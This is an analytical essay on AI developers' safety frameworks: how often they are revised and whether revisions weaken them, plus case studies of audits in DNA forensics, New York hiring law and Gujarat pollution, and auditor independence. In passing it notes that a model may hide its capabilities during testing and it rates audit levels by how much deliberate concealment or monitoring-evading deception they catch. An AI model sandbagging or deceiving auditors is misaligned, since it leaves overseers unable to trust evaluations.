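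It makes more sense to judge a requirement's difficulty against how much it should reduce risk. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of enabling a serious attack during the year it is in use, and such an attack would cause €20 billion of damage. A regulator is considering two requirements: a long report in a standard format, and six weeks of testing by outside experts, which would delay the release.

| | Standard report | Outside testing |
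| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct cost | €0.3 million | €0.9 million |
| Profit lost through delay | None | €30 million |
| Chance of an attack afterwards | 0.99% | 0.7% |
| Expected damage avoided | €2 million | €60 million |
| Damage avoided minus total cost | €1.7 million | €29.1 million |

The report avoids €6.70 of damage for every euro it costs, and the testing avoids about €1.90, so a regulator that considered only the benefit per euro would choose the report. But the testing has a far larger net benefit, even though it costs much more. If the regulator could require both, it probably should, as long as the testing still finds problems that the report misses.

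The result depends on the estimated risk reduction, which is usually the least certain number. If the testing lowered the risk by only 0.15 percentage points, it would prevent €30 million of damage but cost €30.9 million, so it would no longer be worthwhile. A regulator should ask how wrong the estimate would have to be to change the decision. Before doing the calculation, it should check that enough qualified testers exist, because the result is irrelevant if nobody can do the work.

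The developer would see the two requirements differently, because it would pay the full €30.9 million for the testing while most of the €60 million benefit would go to people who might otherwise have been victims of an attack. It could sincerely complain that the testing is too burdensome even if the testing is the better requirement.

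## What does frequent revision show?

The number of times a company has revised its safety framework doesn't show whether it had good reasons for the changes. It may have needed to keep the framework up to date. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because AI systems change constantly. Rules about testing can go out of date too, so a framework that a company hasn't revised for three years probably has some bad ones. But a company that wrote its own framework can also revise a rule because it turns out to be too hard to meet, or because the company is about to break it.

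### How often the documents change

The table covers four developers up to December 2025, when METR listed the framework that each had in force.

| Developer | Versions | Revisions | Months since the first version | Revisions per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 1.0 (September 2023), 2.0 (October 2024), 2.1 (March 2025), 2.2 (May 2025) | 3 | 27 | 1.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.0 (May 2024), 2.0 (February 2025), 3.0 (September 2025) | 2 | 19 | 1.3 |
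| xAI | Draft (February 2025), final (August 2025) | 1 | 10 | 1.2 |
| OpenAI | Beta (December 2023), 2 (April 2025) | 1 | 24 | 0.5 |

These rates depend on small choices about what to count. xAI called its February document a draft, so counting only finished frameworks would give xAI zero revisions.

Anthropic then began revising its policy more often. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists five more versions between February and July 2026, which raises the company's average to 2.8 revisions a year. The other three companies may have sped up too, since the Future of Life Institute found in July that all four had published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached.

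The revisions differ greatly in size, as Anthropic's own descriptions show.

| Version | Effective date | Main changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Replaces preset tests with a general case that a model is far from a threshold; doubles the time allowed between full assessments |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds a weapons threshold; splits the threshold for AI research in two |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excludes more kinds of insider from a security standard |
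| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Rewrites the whole policy |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold and the company's freedom to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Rewords the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Rewords the AI research threshold again; shows fully unredacted risk reports to fewer staff |

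A count of revisions treats a complete rewrite the same as a few changed definitions, and it misses changes made outside the policy. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has kept many of its concrete plans in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it can change without issuing a new version of the policy. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 19 October 2026 the company removed a goal about finding ways round its own safeguards, because it had met the goal almost three months early. Meeting a goal is a good reason to remove it, but the policy's version number would also have stayed the same if Anthropic had given up on the goal.

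Formal standards change much more slowly. ISO reviews each of its standards at least every five years and then confirms, revises or withdraws it. ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023, so its first review is due by the end of 2028. At 2.8 revisions a year, Anthropic would revise its policy 14 times between two ISO reviews. ISO is slow partly because it consults national standards bodies and seeks consensus, which makes it hard for one company to weaken a standard it finds inconvenient. But the same process can leave a bad requirement in place for years.

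### When standards arrive late

Slow standards can also delay a law. The EU's AI Act relies on European standards to turn its general duties for high-risk systems into detailed requirements. Once the EU has formally recognised such a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding part of the Act. In 2023, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by the end of April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The standard for quality management came out in July 2026, about 15 months late. Most of the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August, which would have given companies a few weeks to put the standard into practice.

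The Commission gave the missing standards as a main reason for postponing the duties. In November 2025 it proposed starting the duties once the standards and other guidance were ready, or on a final date if they still weren't. The EU eventually chose fixed dates instead. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives these as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

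The late standards were probably not the only cause of the postponement, which was part of a wider effort to reduce the burden of EU digital rules. Some companies and governments wanted a delay anyway, but the lack of standards gave them a strong practical argument, because it's hard to defend fining a company for not meeting unfinished requirements. An advantage of the fixed dates is that another late standard won't automatically delay the law again.

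### The direction of a change

A revision can make a framework stricter or looser. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, which the company called "a minor revision" (Anthropic, 2026), amended only a footnote, but that footnote defined which attackers the company's stricter security standard had to stop. The revision widened the exclusion from highly sophisticated insiders working for a state to all sophisticated insiders, such as an engineer who plans to steal a model and sell it. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard.

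Anthropic published its reasoning for the change. It argued that the main danger from weapons knowledge came from many people bypassing a model's safeguards, and that the few employees capable of stealing a model added little to that danger. This may be right, but the change still let Anthropic meet the standard with less protection than before.

Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had weakened commitments without a clear justification. They found that firm commitments in xAI's February 2025 version had become things that xAI "may" do in the August 2025 version. The August version introduces its thresholds, metrics and procedures as ones that xAI "may utilize".

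Google DeepMind made two such changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0. Version 2.0 gave a doubling of speed ("2x") as an example of meeting a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, while version 3.0 required a substantial acceleration but gave no number. Version 2.0 also named the internal councils that would review the company's response when a model came close to a threshold, and version 3.0 replaced them with an unnamed governance function. These changes make it harder for outsiders to tell when the company must act and who decides.

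The same revision also extended the framework to cover models that manipulate people and models that might undermine human control. The Future of Life Institute counts this wider coverage as progress. Calling version 3.0 simply stronger or weaker than version 2.0 would therefore be misleading. A company that cares mostly about appearances could add a vague section on a new risk to distract from a weaker rule on an old one, though there is no evidence that Google DeepMind did this.

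### Anthropic's version 3.0

The most disputed revision so far is version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not implement adequate safeguards before its models reached the next level of capability. This commitment did not depend on what other companies did, except under the emergency clause that Titus had criticised. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

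Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest measures are now industry recommendations, and the company writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its remaining promises about delays depend mostly on its rivals. The table shows the position under version 3.4. The first two rows apply only to models that have crossed the threshold for automating AI research.

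| What Anthropic believes about its rivals | What it commits to do |
| --- | --- |
| None will soon have a comparable model | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All that have or will soon have such a model have strong safeguards | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| One has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
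| One is close behind and has weak safeguards | No commitment to delay |

The last row is the most worrying, because a company is most tempted to cut corners when a careless rival is close behind. The commitment in the first row could also lapse before the safeguards are ready. If Anthropic were four months ahead and needed six months to build them, it would lose its lead first and could then proceed without them.

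#### The company's case

Anthropic argues that society should care about the total risk from all developers, not the risk from one company. It applies the reasoning behind its old emergency clause to ordinary competition, where a pause by one careful developer could leave careless ones to determine how fast AI advances. The company admits that this situation has not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

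The company also concluded that its policy had only partly worked. Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to keep what had worked well, fix what had not and make its decisions more transparent. It had hoped other developers would adopt similar policies and governments would turn them into law. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, the company blamed the change on the speed of AI development and the lack of agreement on federal regulation.

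Version 3.0 also requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months and publicly grade its progress on the roadmap. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that rivals pose the same danger, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. With this much reporting, a company that promises less than before might still be easier to hold to account than one that kept its old promise but explained very little.

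#### The critics' case

Critics mainly object that other people had relied on the old promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi credits Anthropic with announcing openly and in advance that it would not keep its commitments. But he argues that breaking them will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust each other, even if making them was a mistake. Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the change at Anthropic, thinks the original promises were a mistake and prefers ambitious goals to specific commitments.

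In a second post, thezvi describes version 3.0 as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time. The post also cites the researcher Peter Wildeford, who argues that if Anthropic doesn't follow its own industry recommendations even while it leads, its experiment in voluntary self-governance has largely failed.

Anthropic's argument is sound if its rivals would carry on regardless. But thezvi credits the original policy with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, which suggests that rivals sometimes follow Anthropic's example. They might also follow when Anthropic lowers its standards.

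OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped their pause pledges, and some of the four companies cite competitors' actions. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute said this "moving goalpost" had undermined frameworks across the board. The similar changes don't establish that the other three copied Anthropic, since all four face similar competition. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Those views may affect the reviewers' opinion of the changes, but anyone can check whether a pledge has changed by comparing the old and new texts.

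#### A pause without a promise

A company can still pause even if it hasn't promised to. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that in late November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. It also delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that chief executive Dario Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks substantial in an industry where leading US companies are often only a few months apart.

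The six-week pause is some evidence that Anthropic takes safety seriously even when no rule forces it to. It also slightly weakens the company's case for dropping the rule, because Anthropic evidently thought it could slow down before its rivals had agreed to. But the old promise might have required a much longer stop, and because this pause was voluntary, Anthropic could decide when to end it.

### A method for coding changes

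Someone who wants to know whether a framework is improving should compare the old and new versions clause by clause. They can give each changed clause one of four codes:

- **Stronger:** the new text forbids something that the old text allowed.
- **Weaker:** the new text allows something that the old text forbade.
- **Clearer:** the new text leaves less room for interpretation, but is no stricter or looser.
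- **Neutral:** the change makes no practical difference.

They should also record whether the company gave a reason for that particular change, and how many days separated it from the nearest major release or safety decision. Recording the number of days is better than recording only whether the two were close together, because any cut-off for "close" is arbitrary.

Blind double scoring would help here too. Two coders would each see the old and new clauses in random order, without the company's name or the dates, and say which is stricter before learning which is newer. This would stop a coder who distrusts xAI from assuming that every change it makes is for the worse.

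The table applies the method to three changes. The third, from version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, reworded the threshold for automating AI research.

| Change | Code | Did the company give a reason? | What was close in time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 drops "2x" | Weaker | Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification | Gemini 3 came out 57 days later |
| Anthropic 3.0 drops the unilateral pause | Weaker | Yes, in detail | Claude Opus 4.6 came out earlier that month |
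| Anthropic 3.4 rewords the research threshold | Clearer or weaker | Yes | The company's next risk report assessed its models as of 15 July, a week later |

Google DeepMind's change could make the threshold stricter, because without a number the company could decide that a speed-up of 1.5 times is already substantial. "Weaker" is still the best code for the change, because the company decides how to interpret the text and has a commercial interest in interpreting it loosely.

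Anthropic's change to its unilateral pause commitment is easy to code as "weaker", because the company may now do something it had promised not to do. The new risk reports are coded separately as "stronger". Subtracting one code from the other would be misleading, because ten new reporting duties might matter less than the loss of one promise to pause.

The research threshold is the hardest to code. A model or a company crosses it if, among other things, AI progress runs at twice its earlier rate and AI's own research is a plausible cause. Anthropic gives an example in which models normally become nine times better in a year, measured by the computing power and efficiency behind them. At twice that rate, they would become 9 × 9 = 81 times better in a year.

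Now suppose that progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI's help, perhaps because chips had become scarce, but AI researchers kept it at ninefold. The slower pace would take two years to produce the same gain (3 × 3 = 9), so AI has doubled the rate of progress. Readers of earlier versions could disagree about whether this crossed the threshold. Version 3.4 makes clear that it does not, because overall progress is no faster than it used to be.

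Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should detect runaway acceleration, and progress might continue at a steady pace even if AI were responsible for half of it. That makes sense, but someone who wanted an early warning would surely like to know that AI had reached that share. The change is "clearer" if the threshold never covered this case and "weaker" if it did. Two careful coders could disagree, and they should record the disagreement instead of forcing one answer.

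### Corrections and retreats

A justified correction and a retreat under pressure can look identical in a framework's text. Anthropic had already changed this threshold once in 2026, because readers could not tell whether it meant doubling overall progress or doubling researchers' productivity, and it admits that the threshold has been hard to define in practice. A company honestly trying to write a good definition will probably revise it several times, but so will one that keeps changing the threshold as its models get closer to it.

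The timing of Anthropic's July rewording of the threshold looks suspicious. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but judges that those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a share prospectus that it had met the threshold. The filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), based this on expected future models and the company's overall rate of progress, not on current models. If Anthropic reworded the threshold so that it would never have to admit crossing it, the plan lasted only four months, though the rewording might still have delayed the admission.

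An earlier case raises the same problem. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. The new version of its policy extended the deadline to six months. A sceptic would say that the company broke a rule and then relaxed it. Anthropic says the short deadline made staff rush, and it admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. Outsiders can partly check this explanation. The longer deadline probably helped if later tests were more thorough, but it only gave the company three more months if they had the same gaps.

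If a company loosens a rule because of its competitors, it should say what those competitors would have to do for it to tighten the rule again. Anthropic does this to some extent in the second row of its commitments, where it promises to match rivals once they all have strong safeguards. A company could also state in advance what evidence would persuade it to change a threshold, since a reason it gives a year before needing one is more believable than one it gives the week before a launch.

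A pattern across many changes is more informative than any single change. If honest corrections were as likely to tighten a framework as to loosen it, the chance that at least nine out of ten would loosen it is only about 1%. The chance that three out of three would loosen it is 12.5%, so a few changes are weak evidence. Honest corrections might also lean one way, for example if a company's first framework was unrealistically strict. But a company that explains every change this way should be able to point to some rules it found too lax.

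A revision's closeness to a model release needs a similar comparison. If a company releases a major model every two months, every revision will fall within about a month of a release, whatever the company's motives. Even a striking coincidence may mean little. The Indian Express reports that on the day Anthropic published version 3.0 of its safety framework, the US defence secretary gave the company until the end of the week to relax its limits on military use. That dispute concerned a different policy, and the complete rewrite of the framework must have taken much longer than a day. Drafts and internal messages from the months before a change would be much better evidence of why a company made it, but outsiders rarely see them.

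## Can an outsider check whether the requirements are met?

An auditor with access to a company's records can see far more than the public, but that access is of little use if the requirements are unclear. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes auditability from transparency. A developer that publishes nothing can still be auditable if it keeps good records and lets an independent auditor read them. Publishing hundreds of pages doesn't make a developer auditable if it promises only "appropriate" testing, because the auditor has no specific standard to compare the records with.

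In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) argue that an audit needs conditions an auditor can verify or observe, and that the available evidence must allow an unambiguous opinion on each one. They drew on their own work at BABL AI, an auditing firm.

### Rewriting a vague clause

A requirement that passes this test usually has six parts:

- a named person or team with the duty
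- an act that someone can observe
- a condition that separates a pass from a fail
- a deadline
- evidence that the company must keep
- access to that evidence for the auditor

Here is a clause with none of them: "Where appropriate, the company will test its most capable models for serious cyber risk and apply suitable safeguards." If the company ran a few tests and decided that its existing safeguards were enough, one auditor could reasonably conclude that it had complied and another that it had not. The table adds the missing parts one at a time.

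| Part added | New text | What two auditors could still dispute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observable act | "The company will run the 100 hacking tasks in Annex A, ten times each, on every model that took more than 10^26 operations to train." | Whether a high score requires the company to do anything |
| Pass condition | "A model that solves at least 50 tasks at least once needs a filter that blocks at least 95% of the 1,000 malicious requests in Annex B." | Whether the company can add the filter a month after launch |
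| Deadline | "The company will complete both tests, and install any filter the model needs, before anyone outside the test team uses the model, including other employees." | Whether a product manager can grant an exception |
| Duty-holder | "The head of security will sign both results, and nobody may waive a test." | What the tests found, if the company has deleted the logs |
| Evidence | "The company will keep complete logs and a copy of the tested model for five years." | Whether the logs support the company's summary, if the auditor sees only the summary |
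| Access | "The auditor may read all the logs and rerun any 20 tasks on the stored model." | Which score counts, if a rerun gives a different one |

Adding the sentence "The first complete run counts" settles the last dispute. Suppose a model solves 53 tasks on 2 March, engineers elsewhere in the company start using it on 9 March, and the filter passes its test on 11 March. Any two auditors should find the same two-day breach. Under the original clause, many auditors would have accepted this because the company tested the model and added a good filter.

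The reruns help deter cheating. If the company had faked five of the 100 results, a random sample of 20 tasks would include at least one of the five about 68% of the time. A mismatch wouldn't prove fraud, because models don't give the same answer every time, but the auditor would know which logs to read closely.

### Following a procedure and getting a good result

Even with the final version of the clause, auditors can establish only that the company ran the tests and met the conditions. The procedure could still fail, since the model may have hidden what it could do during testing, or real attackers may write requests very different from the 1,000 in the annex. Auditors therefore have to assess separately whether the company followed the procedure and whether the procedure worked.

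| What the company did | Followed the procedure? | Did the procedure work? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finished on time, with thorough tests | Yes | Probably |
| Finished on time, with tests that missed what the model could do | Yes | No |
| Finished three days late, with thorough tests | No | Probably |

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy provided for a third-party review about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a review is quicker than a review of outcomes, and the reviewers don't need to be better than the company at testing models. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had missed a deadline and had run tests that left out basic techniques. A procedural reviewer would certainly report the missed deadline but, unless the policy required those techniques, might not report the weak tests, which probably mattered more.

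Outside reviews of Anthropic have since covered substance as well as procedure. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request such reviews since version 3.2. In its review of the mid-2026 risk report, METR considered whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold for automating AI research. A purely procedural reviewer could have skipped that question and simply confirmed that Anthropic published the report on time. G42 promises annual external audits in its framework, and their value will depend partly on whether the auditors assess substance or only procedure.

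Auditors also have to decide who runs the tests. Lam and colleagues distinguish direct assessment, in which the auditor tests the system, from indirect verification, in which the company tests it and the auditor examines the evidence. They built their own method on indirect verification, partly because auditors may be poor judges of tests they run themselves. They accept that direct assessment may protect better against rubber-stamping. For frontier models, a major worry is that the company's tests miss something, which an auditor who never tests the model is unlikely to discover. Letting the auditor rerun a sample of the company's tests is a reasonable compromise, although it only checks tests that the company chose.

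### A standard that weak tests can meet

In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) studied a forensic science standard that failed to secure what its drafters wanted. The standard, ASB 018, dates from 2020 and covers validation of the software that US crime labs use to analyse DNA. Crime scene samples often contain DNA from several people. The software calculates a likelihood ratio, which compares how well the sample fits the theory that the suspect contributed to it with how well it fits the theory that the suspect did not. Before using the software in real cases, a lab must run its own validation study to find out which kinds of sample the software handles reliably.

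The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, say labs have used it in more than 690,000 criminal cases. Courts take the validation studies seriously. In two federal cases, judges excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range the lab had validated. In another, the judge treated compliance with standards as a reason to admit the evidence.

Jin and colleagues treated the validation studies as audits. They analysed the five reports they found in a public repository, all of them about STRmix, which ran to more than 280 pages. Two reports came from a lab in New York City, and one each from labs in Colorado, Palm Beach and Maryland. One researcher listed every "shall" requirement in the standard, chose the most permissive reading wherever the wording was unclear, and looked in each report for a passage that could satisfy each requirement. All five reports passed.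 The group then worked out the drafters' aims from the standard and its factsheet, and compared them with what the labs had reported.

| What the drafters wanted | What labs reported | Why the standard allowed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labs test the software together with the analysts who use it | Two labs gave the software the true number of people in each sample, not an analyst's estimate | Labs must evaluate analysts' inputs, but the standard doesn't say how |
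| Labs set expectations in advance | Maryland found false negative rates of up to 16% and said the software performed "as expected" | Labs must only "address" accuracy |
| Labs test enough samples | Maryland tested precision on one four-person sample, while New York used eight samples in 2021 | Studies must be "sufficient", which the standard doesn't define |
| Labs limit use of the software where it fails | No lab ruled out any kind of sample because of the failures it saw | The standard doesn't require labs to state limits |
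| Third parties can check the results | One New York report left out exact values for people who were not in the samples | The wording on third-party checks is not mandatory |

Analysts' estimates of the number of people in a sample matter because they are often wrong. In New York's 2021 study, analysts underestimated the number in 25 of the 40 five-person samples, and several of the software's errors occurred in samples like these. A lab that uses the true number is testing the software under easier conditions than those in real cases. The New York lab also claimed that a trained analyst would notice and correct certain errors, but it did not test this.

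Only the Maryland report claims to comply with ASB 018. Three of the others predate the standard and the fifth doesn't mention it, so these results don't show that the labs cheated. More worryingly, labs could have claimed compliance without changing how they worked. Jin and colleagues ask whether the standard was meant to improve existing practice or to make it look legitimate.

Five reports are a small sample, since there are probably around 100 for STRmix in the United States, and the labs that publish theirs may not be typical. Two of the five researchers also frequently testify as expert witnesses in cases involving such software, which gives them expertise but perhaps also a point of view. A stricter reader might have failed some of the reports, but the standard still wouldn't be auditable, because competent readers would then disagree about whether the same report meets it.

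Jin and colleagues recommend that drafters say who must do what, set a minimum activity for each requirement, and include the intermediate steps, which are easy to overlook. For example, ASB 018 requires labs to test samples that represent the range they plan to analyse, but never requires them to write that range down. Drafters could fix this by requiring each lab to record the range it chooses. An AI standard could similarly require a developer to state, before it tests a model, which score would make it delay the release.

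### New York's missing audits

In 2023, New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor check it every year for racial and gender bias. The employer must also publish the results and tell applicants about the software.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for these documents at 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. These counts don't show how many employers broke the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions. NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024) quotes Jacob Metcalf, one of the researchers, as saying that this gives employers "almost unlimited discretion" over whether they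 are covered. Each of the 373 employers for which the students found no audit might have had no such tool, might have decided that its tool was out of scope, or might have been breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this ambiguity "null compliance".

The same discretion makes the published audits hard to interpret. They compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio is 0.7, and US regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Nearly all the audits the students found had ratios above 0.8. Most tools may be that fair, but an employer with a bad result could also decide that its tool was out of scope and publish nothing.

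Auditors have a lot of discretion too. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the city's rules largely let them decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit can also exclude data from certain periods, as long as the published results disclose this.

Later counts have the same problem. Gerchick (2025) collected every public report up to early November 2024 and found 44, covering 116 audits, but nobody knows how many there should have been.

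The state then examined how well the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The State Comptroller's auditors looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible violations that the city's agency had missed, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The agency had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state called enforcement "ineffective". According to the Comptroller's summary, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the agency had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post audits. The state's auditors found signs of violations, so better enforcement would help, but the 17 violations are unconfirmed.

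A small change to the law, requiring every large employer to file a short statement each year, would help more. The statement would either link to the employer's audit or list its hiring software and explain why none of it is covered. An employer that filed nothing would clearly be in breach, and the agency could check a sample of the explanations. SB 53 leaves AI developers less room to claim that they aren't covered because it uses thresholds for revenue and computing power, although outsiders often can't tell how much computing power a developer has used.

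### How deep an audit goes

An audit can mean a few weeks of tests or years of monitoring, and a reader who sees only the word "audited" can't tell which. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. They also give cost estimates, which they call very uncertain.

| Level | What the auditor gets | Length and rough cost | What the audit can find | What it can miss |
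| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Ability to query several versions of one system, plus some internal information | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Sample logs, decision records, interviews and the ability to remove safeguards | Months; $1 million or more | Sloppy practices and cherry-picked results | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud |
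| AAL-3 | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment and major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to evade the checks |

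Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 was at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. Some of them work at organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would gain from more demand for audits. But the levels make it harder for an auditor to present a brief examination as thorough.

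An audit's chance of detecting the danger behind the July attack on Hugging Face would have depended on its level. An AAL-1 audit of one of OpenAI's public products would almost certainly have missed it, because the agents were running in an internal research environment. An AAL-2 audit covers the company's practices more broadly, but the auditor examines only a sample, which might not have included that environment. At AAL-3, everything the company does is in scope by default, so the auditor would at least have had the right to examine the environment.

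Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about a whole company from one part of it. For example, a developer might protect its public service well but store its model weights carelessly. An auditor who examined only the service could truthfully report that it was secure, but a thief could steal the weights and run the model without the service's safeguards.

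They also want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. A company could then no longer benefit from giving the auditor nothing to judge, which would prevent the kind of uncertainty that New York has.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Auditors may see everything they need and still not report it honestly. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, a state in western India where many polluting plants must have an outside environmental audit every year. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, moved to a new system, and the rest kept the old one.

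Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technical staff repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while repeat measurements put the share at 59%. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit. The more honest audits also led plants to cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

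The researchers changed several things at once, so the main result doesn't show how much each change contributed. Remeasuring smoke from a chimney is also easier than repeating a judgement about whether an AI model is dangerous. Still, much of the design could carry over to AI. Developers could pay into a common fund, a public body could assign auditors at random from a qualified list, and a second team could rerun a sample of the tests. With few qualified auditors, though, the list might be too short for the choice to be very random.

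Brundage and colleagues say an auditor's payment should not depend on its findings, but they consider this insufficient because the auditor may still hope the company will hire it again. At AAL-3, they would require the money to come from someone other than the company. They also want auditors to avoid depending on a single client. Other industries often limit one client's share of an auditor's fees to 10% or 15%. An auditor paid equally by every client would need at least seven clients to stay below 15%, which is more than half of the twelve developers that had published frameworks by December 2025. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit.

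The general standard for certifiers of management systems already bars them from selling advice on such systems. ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI-specific requirements for certifiers that audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001, including requirements on auditors' competence. But the company being audited still chooses and pays the certifier, as the plants in Gujarat did.

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028, but if developers can choose among competing auditors, lenient ones will have an advantage. A public registry, as in California's Assembly Bill 1405, helps customers find auditors, but registration alone doesn't show that an auditor does good work. Licensing could do more if the state tested applicants and revoked the licenses of auditors who did poor work.

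Someone then has to check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose an oversight body like the one the United States created for company auditors after the Enron accounting scandal. Lam and colleagues cite the accounting scholar Michael Power's "regress of mistrust", in which each new layer of checking needs another layer to check it. The repeat measurements in Gujarat handled this problem fairly well because auditors knew that someone might check any of their readings.

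### What an auditor can't reduce to a rule

Critics often object that auditable rules draw attention away from things that matter more but are harder to check. Verma and colleagues quote Power's description of an audit as "an active process of making things auditable". A company that expects an audit may reorganise its work around whatever leaves good records. A pass-or-fail rule can't fully test whether managers listen to bad news, and staff who spend their week collecting logs have less time to look for dangers nobody has listed.

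Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditors can easily examine what is easiest to inspect instead of what is most risky. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites research in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI examined the model alone, while only 3% examined the full system. A model is easier to test by itself, but serious accidents can come from how the parts of a system work together. The paper gives the example of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. Boeing had updated the control software without adequate review, and pilots had not received enough training to deal with the resulting errors.

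Aviation audits test the whole system to try to prevent accidents caused by how its parts interact. AI auditing is less developed. Davis and colleagues found 58 documents on AI audits that consider how a system's parts fit together, and about two-thirds of them propose an approach without applying an existing one.

The objection is a good reason not to judge a framework by how many of its rules are auditable. One vague promise could matter more than fifty checkable rules about record-keeping if the company takes it seriously. But vague wording doesn't protect what matters either. ASB 018 let labs judge how many samples were sufficient, and one lab tested precision on a single sample.

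A framework can make part of a difficult question checkable and leave the rest to judgement. For instance, it could let any member of the safety team object to a release in writing and require the board to reply before launch. An auditor can easily check whether every objection received a reply before launch. The quality of the replies is a matter of opinion, so the auditor should give reasons for their assessment and let the company respond. Two auditors might still disagree, but readers could see why.

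Auditors also need time to look beyond a checklist. Brundage and colleagues want them to be free to choose their methods and change an audit's scope when they find something unexpected. An auditor with twelve weeks might spend nine on the listed requirements and three on whatever looks most worrying. Findings from those three weeks would be hard to compare between companies, so they belong in the auditor's written opinion rather than in a score.

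## Do better scores or certificates go with safer operation?

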